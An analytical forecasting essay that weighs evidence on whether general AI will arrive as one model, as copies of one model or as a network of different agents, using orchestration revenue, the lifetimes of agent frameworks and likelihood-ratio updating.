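Companies that sell only orchestration receive a tiny part of what customers pay for AI, probably less than 1 per cent. To measure this, let O be the revenue of independent sellers of routing, agent frameworks and software for managing agents, and let M be the revenue of the companies that make the leading models:

orchestration share = O / (O + M)

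OpenAI's own agent tools count towards M, because OpenAI isn't independent of its models.

If general AI is arriving as one model, orchestration's share of the market should stay small or shrink, since models will do the orchestration themselves. If it is arriving as a network of agents, customers need something to find the right agents and combine their work, and they may pay a lot for it. They may also pay nothing, because the network Tomašev and colleagues describe could run without a central orchestrator, on shared protocols that nobody charges for. Even a single general model would need software to log its actions and limit its access, so some independent sellers could do well in that case too. A large and growing share would therefore be fair evidence for a network, but a small share would be only weak evidence against one.

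### A rough ratio

LangChain makes free frameworks that connect models to tools and link several agents into one workflow. Its revenue comes from LangSmith, a paid suite for building, testing and monitoring agents, according to *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* (Deutscher, 2026). *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* (Dina, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 organisations use LangSmith. LangChain doesn't disclose its revenue. The last published estimate was $12 million to $16 million a year in mid-2025. In October 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that this was "low for where we are today".

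The research firm Sacra estimates OpenRouter's 2026 revenue at $160 million (*OpenRouter*). In August the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for a reported $8 billion, or 50 times that revenue. If investors valued LangChain at the same multiple, its revenue would be about $60 million a year. At a multiple of 20, it would be $150 million.

The model makers are far larger than the orchestration companies. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, estimates in its annual report on enterprise AI, *2026* (2026), that companies were spending $177 billion a year on deploying AI by September, and that 69 per cent of it went to the frontier labs.

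| | Revenue per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | $160 million | Sacra's estimate for 2026 |
| LangChain | $60–150 million | Guess from its valuation |
| Anthropic | $68 billion | Third quarter times four |
| All frontier labs, from companies | $122 billion | 69 per cent of Menlo's $177 billion |

OpenRouter and LangChain together therefore have a share of about 0.2 per cent, or 0.14 per cent if LangChain still earned only $16 million. Including other independent sellers, such as CrewAI, would raise the share. If they brought the total to $1 billion and M included only Anthropic's revenue, it would be 1.4 per cent. A reasonable range is 0.1 to 1.5 per cent, and most of the uncertainty is about O.

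The range would be much wider without a fixed definition of the market. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited figures for 2025, which run from Menlo's $37 billion for American companies' spending on generative AI to Gartner's $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. Any seller's share would be 40 times smaller under Gartner's figure than under Menlo's. Broad categories can also make orchestration look too big. Menlo's 2025 survey, as summarised in *Executive Summary*, found about eight times as much spending on access to models ($12.5 billion) as on AI infrastructure ($1.5 billion), but the infrastructure figure covers storage and retrieval as well as orchestration.

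Orchestration's share of the market is small but growing. In May 2025, OpenRouter was earning about $400,000 a month, or $4.8 million a year. Menlo's figures imply that the frontier labs earned about $16.5 billion from companies that year, so OpenRouter's revenue was 0.03 per cent of theirs. It is now 0.13 per cent, more than four times as much. But the growth may be slowing. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* gives annualised revenue of $140 million in July, and another month of 29 per cent growth would have brought it to $181 million.

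If general AI is arriving as a network of agents, we would expect orchestration's share of the market to rise, but lower prices explain much of the current rise. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) links OpenRouter's growth to closer scrutiny of AI costs and to cheaper Chinese models that are good enough for many tasks. A developer who uses OpenRouter to find a cheaper model is replacing one model with another, not combining them.

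### Which platforms companies choose

Most companies coordinate their agents with tools from a model maker. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August VentureBeat survey of 169 qualified respondents at organisations with at least 100 employees. Of the 162 who named a primary platform for orchestration, 33 per cent chose OpenAI's, 24 per cent Google's and 11 per cent Anthropic's, a total of 68 per cent. The other 32 per cent probably includes Microsoft, which led in July, so independent vendors probably have less than that.

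The order of the vendors means little. Microsoft led in the spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August, with a different sample each time. Even in a random sample of 162, OpenAI's nine-point lead over Google would have a margin of error of almost 12 points, and these respondents selected themselves.

Companies don't seem eager to depend on one supplier. The median company runs three orchestration platforms at once, according to *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026). In the same August survey, 26 per cent of respondents expected a model provider to run their control plane by the end of 2026, while 33 per cent expected a hybrid of a provider's tools and outside ones. The control plane is the layer that controls which agents exist and what each may access.

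This should help independent sellers, who offer the freedom to change models. But that freedom is less useful if changing models is hard for other reasons. In VentureBeat's October survey, Marshall found that among respondents whose companies had replaced a model in a live system, 45 per cent either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model. Redirecting requests with a router can take one line of code, but someone still has to rewrite the prompts and tests.

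### Orchestration that earns no separate revenue

Model makers sell orchestration and models together. According to Nexithon Technologies' *LangChain Raised $300M at a $3B Valuation* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft now supply their own agent scaffolds, and Sacra warns that companies may choose these bundled tools over LangChain's even if doing so makes it harder to switch models.

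Bundled prices can include far more orchestration revenue than the independents earn. Menlo estimates that revenue from the labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Customers pay one price for a model and the scaffold around it, and all of it counts towards M. If only a tenth of that revenue were for the scaffold, it would come to $2.4 billion, or 15 times OpenRouter's revenue. Moving it from M to O would raise the orchestration share to about 2 per cent. Application sellers also bundle orchestration into their products. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, the most successful mixture of 2026, set its Terminal-Bench record by coordinating several companies' models, but its revenue doesn't count towards O because GitHub belongs to Microsoft.

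Revenue figures also miss orchestration done with free software. vLLM, an open-source project for running models, has added its own version of OpenRouter's Fusion to its router. According to vLLM's *Beyond One Model*, an operator can choose the panel of models, the judge and the kinds of request that go to the panel, and can run the whole panel on its own machines. The router can even accept requests addressed to OpenRouter's Fusion, so customers can switch without rewriting their software. A company that does this may get the same benefit from orchestration as an OpenRouter customer, but it pays only for the models and the hardware. LangChain's revenue also greatly understates how fast its free tools have spread. Their downloads rose from about 90 million a month in 2025 to 350 million in November 2026, though automated systems often download the same library repeatedly.

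Owners of models can also make outside orchestration more expensive. On 4 April 2026, Anthropic changed its terms to stop Claude Pro and Max subscribers from using their subscriptions through other companies' agent frameworks, such as OpenClaw, according to *Frontier Model Dynamics* (Wong, 2026), a personal page of automatically compiled summaries. The rule applies to subscriptions, which have a fixed monthly price, and not to access bought by the token. If a subscription costs $100 a month and the same amount of work costs $400 by the token, an outside framework has to be worth $300 a month more than Anthropic's own tool before a subscriber will choose it. The framework could therefore lose most of its customers even if it remains as useful as before.

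Anthropic might make such a rule because outside frameworks threaten its business, or because automated agents use far more computing than a fixed price covers. A forecaster can't tell how much the frameworks added to the model's abilities from the resulting fall in their revenue.

### Why the scarcer layer gets the profit

A model and a router are complementary goods, like a printer and ink, since each is worth more with the other. When customers buy two complementary goods, the seller that is harder to replace gets most of the money, even if the other good adds a lot of the value. This is because no seller can charge much more than

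highest price = price of the next-best alternative + extra value over that alternative

Suppose a job is worth $10 to a customer with a model alone and $16 with the same model and a good router, so the router adds $6. If several companies offer equally good routers that cost 10 cents per job to run, competition pushes the router's price down to about 10 cents. If only one model can do the job, its maker can charge up to $15.90. At that price, the router's seller gets 0.6 per cent of the customer's spending, even though the router adds 37.5 per cent of the value.

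Now suppose that five equally good models can do the job for $1, and only one company has a router that adds the $6. Competition holds the price of a model at about $1, while the router's owner can charge up to $6. At that price, orchestration gets 86 per cent of the money. Its share has changed because the number of competitors has changed, while the router adds as much as before.

The market of 2026 looks more like the first case. Menlo finds that open-source models have 19 per cent of usage but 4 per cent of spending, while the frontier labs' share of spending rose from 50 to 69 per cent in a year. Customers are paying for the best models because they can't get them elsewhere. Scaffolds could still matter a great deal. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, told VentureBeat that a company will probably see bigger differences between scaffolds than between the current frontier models.

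Wong argues that the leading models are becoming interchangeable, which gives customers more power over prices, and that scaffolds, data and distribution will be the lasting advantages. If he is right, orchestration's share of the market will rise. But it could rise because three companies had each built nearly the same general model, and general AI would then be arriving on the monolithic path.

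The price of OpenRouter is a poor guide for the same reason. A buyer might pay 50 times revenue without expecting orchestration to become very profitable. Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, suggests that routing could become a commodity and that this would suit Stripe, which can use OpenRouter to build relationships with customers instead of seeking the highest margin on every request. A company often gains when a product that complements its own becomes cheaper. OpenRouter could therefore handle much more of the world's AI traffic and earn less from it.

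The orchestration share is very weak evidence of whether general AI is arriving as one model or as a network of agents. We would expect a share near 0.2 per cent if one model did everything, but also if orchestration were essential but easy to copy, or if the labs supplied it themselves. The share also can't distinguish a single model from a team of copies, because a lab would sell both under the same price list.

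### What to count instead of revenue

The amount customers spend through routers is more informative than what the routers earn. OpenRouter charges about 5 per cent on top of what its customers spend on models, so revenue of $160 million implies about $3.2 billion of spending. That spending equals 2.6 per cent of the frontier labs' revenue from companies, 20 times the share that OpenRouter's own revenue represents.

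OpenRouter's share of tokens is larger still, because its customers favour cheap models. Menlo Ventures' *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* put its volume at 15 to 30 per cent of Google's and 20 to 40 per cent of OpenAI's, when it was processing about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a year. That would be about 8 to 15 per cent of the three companies' combined volume, without adjusting for tokens that two of them both count. By August, OpenRouter's volume had more than doubled, to over 10 trillion tokens a day, according to OpenRouter (2026).

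But these tokens mostly measure access to models. A developer who sends every request to the same model through OpenRouter adds to the total without orchestrating anything. Agents produce 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, but that figure includes single agents working in a loop as well as agents working in teams.

A better measure would be the share of all tokens used in jobs where models from at least two companies contributed to the same result. Switching to a backup when the first model is unavailable shouldn't count. Operators could already collect much of this data, since vLLM's router can record which models took part in each panel and how many tokens they used. OpenRouter could publish how much of its traffic goes to Fusion. Surveys could also help. In June, 68 per cent of respondents in VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* planned to adopt,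 add or replace an orchestration platform within a year, but VentureBeat didn't ask whether they were moving towards the big platforms' built-in tools or specialist sellers.

Even when a job combines models, the only reason may be to save money. Adobe's marketing agent uses a cheaper model to select the right context and then passes the prompt to a larger one, which could probably do both steps. Rerunning a random sample of such jobs with only the strongest model would show how many need more than one model.

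## How quickly do new models make agent frameworks obsolete?

A new model can make one part of a scaffold useless within two months. Whole agent frameworks last longer, and they often fall out of use for reasons that have little to do with better models. If general AI is arriving as one model, each release should take over more of what frameworks do, so frameworks should become obsolete quickly. But frameworks could also become obsolete quickly if general AI is arriving as a network of agents and better frameworks keep replacing older ones. A forecaster therefore needs to know why a framework fell out of use as well as when.

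### Why a useful part becomes a cost

Engineers add a part to a scaffold because the model does something badly. The part is worth having if

(q₁ − q₀)V > c

where q₀ is the model's chance of success without the part, q₁ is its chance with the part, V is the value of a successful job and c is what the part costs to run. Suppose a checking agent costs $5 on a job worth $100. If it raises an older model's success rate from 60 to 75 per cent, it adds $15 of value. If a newer model succeeds 92 per cent of the time alone and 94 per cent with the checker, the same $5 buys only $2 of value. The checker still catches errors, but it now loses money.

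In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described how a new model made part of a scaffold for building web applications unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as its context filled, so the scaffold periodically cleared the context and started a fresh agent with notes from the last one. Opus 4.5, released about two months after Sonnet 4.5, mostly did not have this problem, and the engineer removed the resets, which Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says had become "dead weight".

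Opus 4.6 followed about ten weeks later and no longer needed the sprints in which the scaffold had made the model build one feature at a time. Without them, it still worked coherently for more than two hours. The engineer kept a planning agent because the model attempted a less ambitious app without it. The engineer also kept an evaluator agent, which clicked through the finished app looking for faults. The evaluator was no longer worth running on easier jobs, but on a music program it still found serious gaps, such as a record button that didn't record anything.

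It was hard to tell which parts had become useless. The engineer first cut the scaffold back drastically and couldn't match the original results, then removed one part at a time. This is one person's judgement of a few apps, so it is better evidence of how new models make scaffolding obsolete than of how quickly they do it.

A model sometimes does better when it takes over a decision from the scaffold. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3 to 61.6 per cent when the model could filter the output of its own tools.

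Better models also make new parts worth building. Anthropic's engineers at first gave Claude a single container, an isolated environment for running code, because earlier models couldn't manage several. As models improved, the single container began to limit them, so the engineers built a system that connects one model to many containers. The engineer who removed the sprints concluded that the space of interesting scaffolds "moves" as models improve and doesn't shrink. If that is right, individual parts will go out of date quickly whether general AI arrives as one model or as a network of agents, so their obsolescence is weak evidence for a single model.

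### Four frameworks and their successors

| Framework | Released | Successor | Time until successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | March 2023 | None; it became a platform for building agents | – |
| Microsoft's AutoGen | September 2023 | Microsoft Agent Framework, October 2025 | 24 months |
| SWE-agent | May 2024 | mini-SWE-agent, July 2025 | 14 months |
| OpenAI's Swarm | October 2024 | OpenAI Agents SDK, March 2025 | 5 months |

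AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop where the model set itself subtasks, carried them out and planned again. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, report that it gained 111,967 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, in one month. However, it attracted fewer than 9 contributors per 1,000 stars, compared with 41 for LangChain. The excitement faded because GPT-4 was too weak for the framework and often got stuck repeating the same steps. But the basic loop is now part of almost every agent.

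Swarm and AutoGen ended because their owners replaced them, not because either company had decided that models no longer needed orchestration. OpenAI had presented Swarm as an experiment for teaching how agents hand work to each other, and it kept the handovers in the successor it built for real products. Microsoft combined AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, another of its frameworks, and the result still coordinates several agents.

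SWE-agent is the clearest case of a better model doing work that once needed a framework. *SWE-agent* (2024) introduced a scaffold for fixing software, with special commands for searching, viewing and editing files. A year later, its developers wrote a simpler agent with a core of about 100 lines of code and no special commands. The model types into an ordinary command line instead. According to the project's PyPI page, *mini-swe-agent*, much of the earlier tooling is no longer needed to build a useful agent, and most users should use the short version by default.

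Gemini 3 Pro solved 74 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with the short version of SWE-agent. In 2024, the full version with GPT-4 Turbo had solved 12.5 per cent of the original SWE-bench. The developers say only that the short version works "nearly as well" as the full one, so most of the gain must come from the better model and from the Verified tasks, which human reviewers had screened. The developers still recommend the full version to researchers who want to compare sets of tools or ways of handling an agent's history.

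A short scaffold can still use more than one model. According to the same page, switching at random between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 improved the short agent's performance. SWE-agent's decline is therefore good evidence that models no longer need special tools for editing files, but weaker evidence that one model is enough.

### Folding several agents into one

In October 2026, Anthropic advised its business customers to use fewer subagents. Its *Building agents* (2026) recommends moving the work of routers, planners and subject specialists into the main agent's loop. In comparisons at several companies, a single agent with "skills" (instructions it loads only when a task needs them) frequently did better than either a team of subagents or one enormous prompt, and was often cheaper and faster. A clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would handle most of what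 many proposed designs are meant to do.

KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German report on the advice, adds that one customer's agent became about twice as fast, and that Anthropic cut the standing instructions in Claude Code by more than 80 per cent for its newer models. Merging agents can also introduce errors. After one support agent took over its specialists' work, it answered a question about a delivery date without looking the date up, though the shipping specialist used to do so.

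Better models are only part of the reason for the change. Anthropic found that companies often gave each department its own subagent. Those subagents may not have helped with older models either, so removing them doesn't show that models have improved. Anthropic also sells the platform the advice is for, and a company that replaces separate subagents with one Claude loop can no longer send some of the work to a competitor's model.

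The case for single agents is older than the current models. Neubig made it in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* when GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were recent, drawing on his work on OpenHands, a framework for programming agents. His example was CodeR, which used one model in five roles: a manager, an agent that reproduced the bug, one that located it, one that edited the code and one that checked the fix. The checker couldn't search for another file if it needed one, because only the locator had the search tools. Every handover could also lose details, and engineers had to maintain five sets of instructions. Neubig proposed one agent with all the tools. He thought the hard part was giving it the right instructions without overloading it, and suggested retrieving them as needed, which is roughly what skills now do.

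Anthropic and Neubig both still see a place for teams of agents, for different reasons. Anthropic would keep subagents when a full context measurably harms a single agent, when several tasks can run in parallel with fresh contexts, or when one agent picks the wrong tools or faces conflicting instructions. Better models could solve the problems with context, tools and instructions, and copies of one model can do the parallel work. Neubig would keep separate agents when one has privileged information or when they act for different people. Better models won't remove those reasons, because a buyer's agent still shouldn't share its highest price with the seller's agent. Neubig's reasons are therefore stronger grounds for expecting a lasting network, although all its agents could still run on the same model.

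Checking work may be another lasting reason to use separate agents. Willison (2026) thinks subagents mainly save space in the main agent's context, and that the main agent can review its own output if it has tokens to spare. But when the Anthropic engineer built apps, agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. It was easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical, though that evaluator was a copy of the same model.

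### Why companies change more slowly

Companies may keep an old scaffold long after a new model makes it unnecessary. Marshall reports that in VentureBeat's October 2026 survey, 47 per cent of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year but kept the application around it. Of these, 70 per cent said the change took weeks or more of further engineering, including 36 per cent who said it took more than a month. Only 13 per cent said it took almost none.

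This is evidence against rapid obsolescence in practice, because a company that faces a month of work for each new model will skip some. An infrastructure manager at Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, said he would probably keep the existing model in a production system. PayPal decided to fine-tune less, partly because it has to repeat the training whenever it changes models.

Obsolescence could also explain the weeks of engineering. Engineers may have spent them removing instructions and checks that the new model didn't need, and the survey didn't ask which parts they changed. However, this doesn't easily explain the 45 per cent that had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model. A scaffold that the new model no longer needed would more often waste money than lower performance. Many scaffolds probably suit the way a particular model behaves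 as well as making up for its weaknesses, so they can work badly with a new model even if it hasn't taken over any of their functions.

### How to measure a framework's lifetime

The lag before a raw model matches a scaffold's record measures how long one result lasts. To measure how long frameworks last, a forecaster can list those released in a certain period and record how many survive to a given age. If a share S survives after time t, and frameworks end at a constant rate, the half-life is

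half-life = t·ln 2 / ln(1/S)

A forecaster first has to decide when a framework counts as obsolete. Archiving is easy to date, but many owners abandon a project without archiving it. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) counts a project as inactive after 180 days without a change to its code. An announced successor also marks a clear end point. The best definition for judging which path AI is taking is that a framework is obsolete when it no longer raises the newest model's score above what a simple loop achieves, but this requires new tests after every model release.

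The four frameworks in the table can serve as a small example, with an announced successor as the end. All four were released at least 25 months ago, and only AutoGPT reached that age without a successor, so S is 1/4:

half-life = 25 × ln 2 / ln 4 = 12.5 months

If the cut-off were 23 months instead of 25, AutoGen would also count as a survivor. S would then be 1/2 and the half-life 23 months, nearly double the estimate at 25 months. If AutoGPT's change into a platform counted as an end, there would be no survivors at 25 months, and the formula would give a half-life of zero.

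The choice of frameworks is a bigger problem. All four are famous, three of them partly because they had a successor, which makes frameworks look shorter-lived than they are. The sample also leaves out small projects abandoned after a month, which makes frameworks look longer-lived. The 15 large frameworks that Zhang and colleagues studied would be a better sample, but they still wouldn't include frameworks that failed before becoming large.

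A larger dataset shows that the rate isn't constant either. *GHAgentCI* (2026) tracked code repositories that ran coding agents automatically on GitHub. An estimated 10 per cent had stopped within a month, 20 per cent within three months and 44 per cent within a year. The formula gives a different half-life for each period:

| Time after adoption | Share still using agents | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|
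| 1 month | 90% | 6.6 months |
| 3 months | 80% | 9.3 months |
| 12 months | 56% | 14.3 months |

Many users apparently try an agent briefly and drop it, while those who keep it past the trial tend to stay. Extrapolating from the first month would therefore predict that agents disappear about twice as fast as they did. Not all the repositories decided independently, since 33 belonging to the software company Pulumi removed their agents together. These figures measure how long a repository uses any agent, so replacing one agent with another doesn't count as an end.

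The lifetimes of agent frameworks are informative only when compared with those of similar software. In the study of robustness software, 22 of the 27 unarchived tools were inactive by January 2026. Better models probably didn't cause this, because those tools test models rather than make up for their weaknesses. Open-source projects often end when a research grant runs out or a developer loses interest. If agent frameworks become inactive no faster than other machine-learning software of the same age and size, better models may not be shortening their lifetimes.

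### Three causes that favour different paths

A framework may become obsolete because newer models can do the work without it, as mostly happened to SWE-agent. This is evidence that general AI is arriving as one model, especially if a single agent in a simple loop does as well as the old framework when both run on the newest model. It isn't decisive, because a network also benefits when each of its agents requires less scaffolding.

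A framework can also become unnecessary because the model now starts and coordinates copies of itself. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that Claude often starts subagents without being asked. It suggests requesting them when a job involves reading ten or more files or has at least three independent parts. Anthropic also offers agent teams, in which Claude starts and supervises several coordinated sessions. An outside framework for coordinating agents could therefore lose all its users while the number of agents per job rose. This would be evidence for copies of one model, but a forecaster who looked only at the framework's loss of users would wrongly count it as evidence for a single agent. Users can assign a different model to a subagent, so the logs should record both the number of agents and which models they used.

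The remaining cause is competition from other frameworks. Swarm and AutoGen, for example, lost to their owners' newer products. Model makers can also win customers from independent frameworks by running the agents themselves. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes Managed Agents, a service in which customers define the task, tools and limits, and Anthropic runs the agent. These replacements are almost no evidence about whether general AI will arrive as one model or as a network, because customers still want orchestration and get it from a different product. They would be evidence for a network only if the winning framework got better results by combining models with different skills.

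Of the three frameworks in the table that had successors, only SWE-agent was replaced mainly because models had improved. If each cause of replacement acts independently at a constant rate, better models account for about a third of the total rate, and the half-life from that cause alone would be 37.5 months instead of 12.5. One case is far too few for a reliable estimate, but a forecaster who attributes every framework's replacement to better models could easily make absorption look several times faster than it is.

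## How far should a forecaster update on each indicator?

On plausible but illustrative numbers, the evidence up to December 2026 lowers the probability that general AI will first arrive as a network of different agents from 25 per cent to about 16 per cent. The evidence barely distinguishes between one model alone and a team of copies. The likelihood ratios behind this result are judgements, and a forecaster who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate.

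The calculation compares three hypotheses about which kind of system becomes general first. Only one can be true, but developers can work on all three kinds of system at once. Genewein and colleagues say that progress on one route beyond general AI may speed up the others. The same probably applies to these three kinds of system, so many of the year's results were likely whichever hypothesis is true.

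Suppose a forecaster starts with 40 per cent on one model alone, 35 on copies and 25 on different agents. She would expect roughly the following:

| Indicator | One model alone | Copies of one model | Different agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record holders | Plain models; scaffolds lead briefly | Systems that run many copies | Mixtures, for long periods |
| Research results | One agent per problem | Large teams of one model | Teams that mix models |
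| Mixed-model panels | Little gain from any panel | Gains mostly from extra copies | Gains mostly from differences |
| Teams at equal budget | No advantage | Teams of copies win | Mixed teams win |
| Trend with capability | Teams' lead shrinks to zero | Copies' lead lasts or grows | Mixed teams pull ahead of copies |
| Specialised deployments | General models do nearly everything | The same | Specialists do what general models can't |
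| Orchestration's market share | Small | Small, because labs bundle it | Any size, more often large |
| Framework lifetimes | Short; simple loops take over | Short; models start their own subagents | Better ways of mixing models take over |

She then asks how probable the actual evidence was under each hypothesis. For example, she might give the equal-budget results a 60 per cent chance if one model reaches general AI first, 30 per cent if copies do and 42 per cent if different agents do. Dividing by 60 gives ratios of 1, 0.5 and 0.7. The results count less against different agents than against copies because nearly all the teams in those tests were made up of copies.

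The next table gives such ratios for every indicator, relative to one model alone, with a plausible range in brackets. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Indicator | Copies | Different agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record holders | 1.0 (0.8–1.3) | 0.8 (0.6–1.1) | Single models lead most leaderboards, but few mixtures enter and one holds a record |
| Research results | 1.25 (0.9–1.7) | 0.75 (0.6–1.0) | Copies did the big formalisations; no known mixed team, but labs prefer their own models |
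| Mixed-model panels | 1.5 (1.0–2.0) | 1.2 (0.8–2.0) | Panels gained, mostly without mixing, on larger budgets |
| Teams at equal budget | 0.5 (0.3–0.8) | 0.7 (0.5–1.0) | Most of the advantage disappeared |
| Trend with capability | 1.1 (0.7–1.6) | 1.0 (0.7–1.4) | Newer models cooperate better, but the trend is unclear |
| Specialised deployments | 1.0 (0.9–1.1) | 0.85 (0.7–1.05) | Specialists are mostly cheaper, not more able |
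| Orchestration's market share | 1.0 (0.95–1.05) | 0.95 (0.85–1.05) | A small share fits every hypothesis |
| Framework lifetimes | 1.1 (0.9–1.3) | 0.95 (0.8–1.1) | Models absorbed some parts and now start subagents |

This section gives ranges because a hypothesis as broad as "different agents" doesn't fix a single probability for each result. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (2014) allows several likelihood functions for one hypothesis, which gives upper and lower bounds on the posterior. A forecaster could also split the hypothesis. For instance, a network inside one company would produce almost no orchestration revenue, while an open market of agents might produce a lot.

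Multiplying the central ratios gives 1.134 for copies and 0.387 for different agents. The starting probabilities then become

40 × 1 : 35 × 1.134 : 25 × 0.387 = 40 : 39.7 : 9.7

or 45, 44 and 11 per cent after rescaling to add up to 100. This calculation treats the eight indicators as independent, which they aren't.

### Counting the same fact several times

One model release can move several indicators together. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra found the ten mathematical results announced around the start of August, and Astra later set the FrontierMath record, so one model changed both the research results and the record holders. The team experiments also overlap, because Kim and colleagues' data contribute to both the equal-budget results and the evidence for a ceiling. Both market indicators include usage figures from OpenRouter.

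The rule for averaging models with correlated errors also provides a correction here. If k sources have normally distributed errors and every pair has correlation ρ, the number of independent sources they are worth is

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Three sources with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 1.5 independent ones. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exact values for a different case, in which each report says yes or no and is right 65 per cent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3 independent reports when their errors were unrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1 when they were copies. The formula gives 1.88 at 0.3 and 1.36 at 0.6, so it would still slightly overcount the evidence in those cases.

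Using only one indicator from each group would be the opposite mistake. Shao and colleagues told language models to count each source once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities because they had discarded real evidence.

The forecaster applies the correction by multiplying the ratios within a group and raising the product to the power 1/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. The correlations below are guesses.

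| Group | Correlation | Worth | Copies | Different agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases: records, research results, frameworks | 0.5 | 1.5 indicators | 1.17 | 0.75 |
| Team experiments: panels, equal budgets, trend | 0.25 | 2 indicators | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Markets: specialists, orchestration | 0.5 | 1.33 indicators | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| All groups multiplied | | | 1.03 | 0.58 |

The posterior is now 44 per cent for one model, 40 for copies and 16 for different agents. Ignoring dependence made the case against a network look much stronger than it was. The groups of indicators probably also overlap, because better models affect both experiments and markets. Treating all eight indicators as one group with a correlation of 0.5 would put the probability of different agents at 21 per cent.

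### Why market figures get ratios near 1

A market figure usually has several possible causes, and most of them have nothing to do with the path. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance, on any hypothesis, that routers are easy to copy. If they are, orchestration's share of revenue will almost certainly be small, say with 95 per cent probability, whichever path AI is on. If they aren't, a small share has a 90 per cent chance if one model gets there first and only 30 per cent if different agents do. Then

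P(small share | one model) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.945

P(small share | different agents) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885

The ratio is 0.94. If the forecaster knew that routers were hard to copy, it would be 0.30/0.90, or one third.

Slow adoption has the same effect. Tomašev and colleagues compare AI with electricity and information technology, where companies had to pay for reorganisation before they saw the gains. A small market in 2026 is therefore still compatible with a large network a few years later.

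A controlled experiment can rule out many of these other explanations, so its result can justify a ratio far from 1 if the test is large enough and uses current models on varied tasks. The equal-budget ratios in the table are no further from 1 than 0.5 and 0.7 because many of the tests used small or old models on exam questions.

Raising different agents' ratio for mixed-model panels from 1.2 to the top of its range, 2.0, would raise their final probability from 16 to 21 per cent. Doing the same for orchestration's market share would raise it only to 17 per cent.

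### Other assumptions

The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions and for another forecaster, who starts out favouring a network. Each entry gives the percentages for one model, copies and different agents, in that order. Some entries don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Calculation | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities | 40 / 35 / 25 | 20 / 30 / 50 |
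| Indicators treated as independent | 45 / 44 / 11 | 27 / 46 / 26 |
| Indicators grouped | 44 / 40 / 16 | 25 / 39 / 36 |
| Grouped, with the square root of every ratio | 42 / 38 / 20 | 23 / 34 / 43 |
| Grouped, different agents' ratios all at the low end | 50 / 45 / 5 | 34 / 52 / 14 |
| Grouped, different agents' ratios all at the high end | 30 / 27 / 43 | 12 / 18 / 70 |

A sceptic who thinks each indicator is only half as informative can take the square root of every ratio. A network still becomes less likely, from either starting point. That conclusion fails only if several ratios are well above their central values, and the last row requires all of them to be at the high end. Since the ranges allow this, the case against a network is modest.

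Whether one model or copies comes out as more likely depends almost entirely on the forecaster's starting odds. The combined ratio between them is 1.03, because research results and panels favour copies while equal-budget tests count against them. It would be 0.26 if the copies' ratios were all at the low ends of their ranges, and 3.5 if they were all at the high ends.

The two forecasters also remain far apart after updating on the evidence. Their probabilities for a network fall from 25 and 50 per cent to 16 and 36 per cent.

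### How a question's wording can decide the answer

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive don't show how likely it is to arrive as one model rather than as a network of agents. In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first general one. Both questions require a unified system, integrated enough, for example, to explain how it answered an exam question or report its progress in a video game. Metaculus excludes a collection of subsystems each specialised for one of the tests.

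One general model would qualify, and copies of it working behind one interface probably would too. A mixture of general models, such as Sakana's Fugu, is harder to classify. A patchwork of narrow specialists would not qualify, even if it could do everything people do.

Suppose a patchwork becomes general in 2028 and a single model follows in 2030. The Metaculus question could then resolve to 2030. Someone who expected this sequence would enter the same date as someone who expected no general AI of any kind before 2030, so we can't tell from the forecast which path either person expected. The date may also depend on what else Metaculus's definition covers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the definition includes robotics, which is lagging, but doesn't require a system to work independently over long periods.

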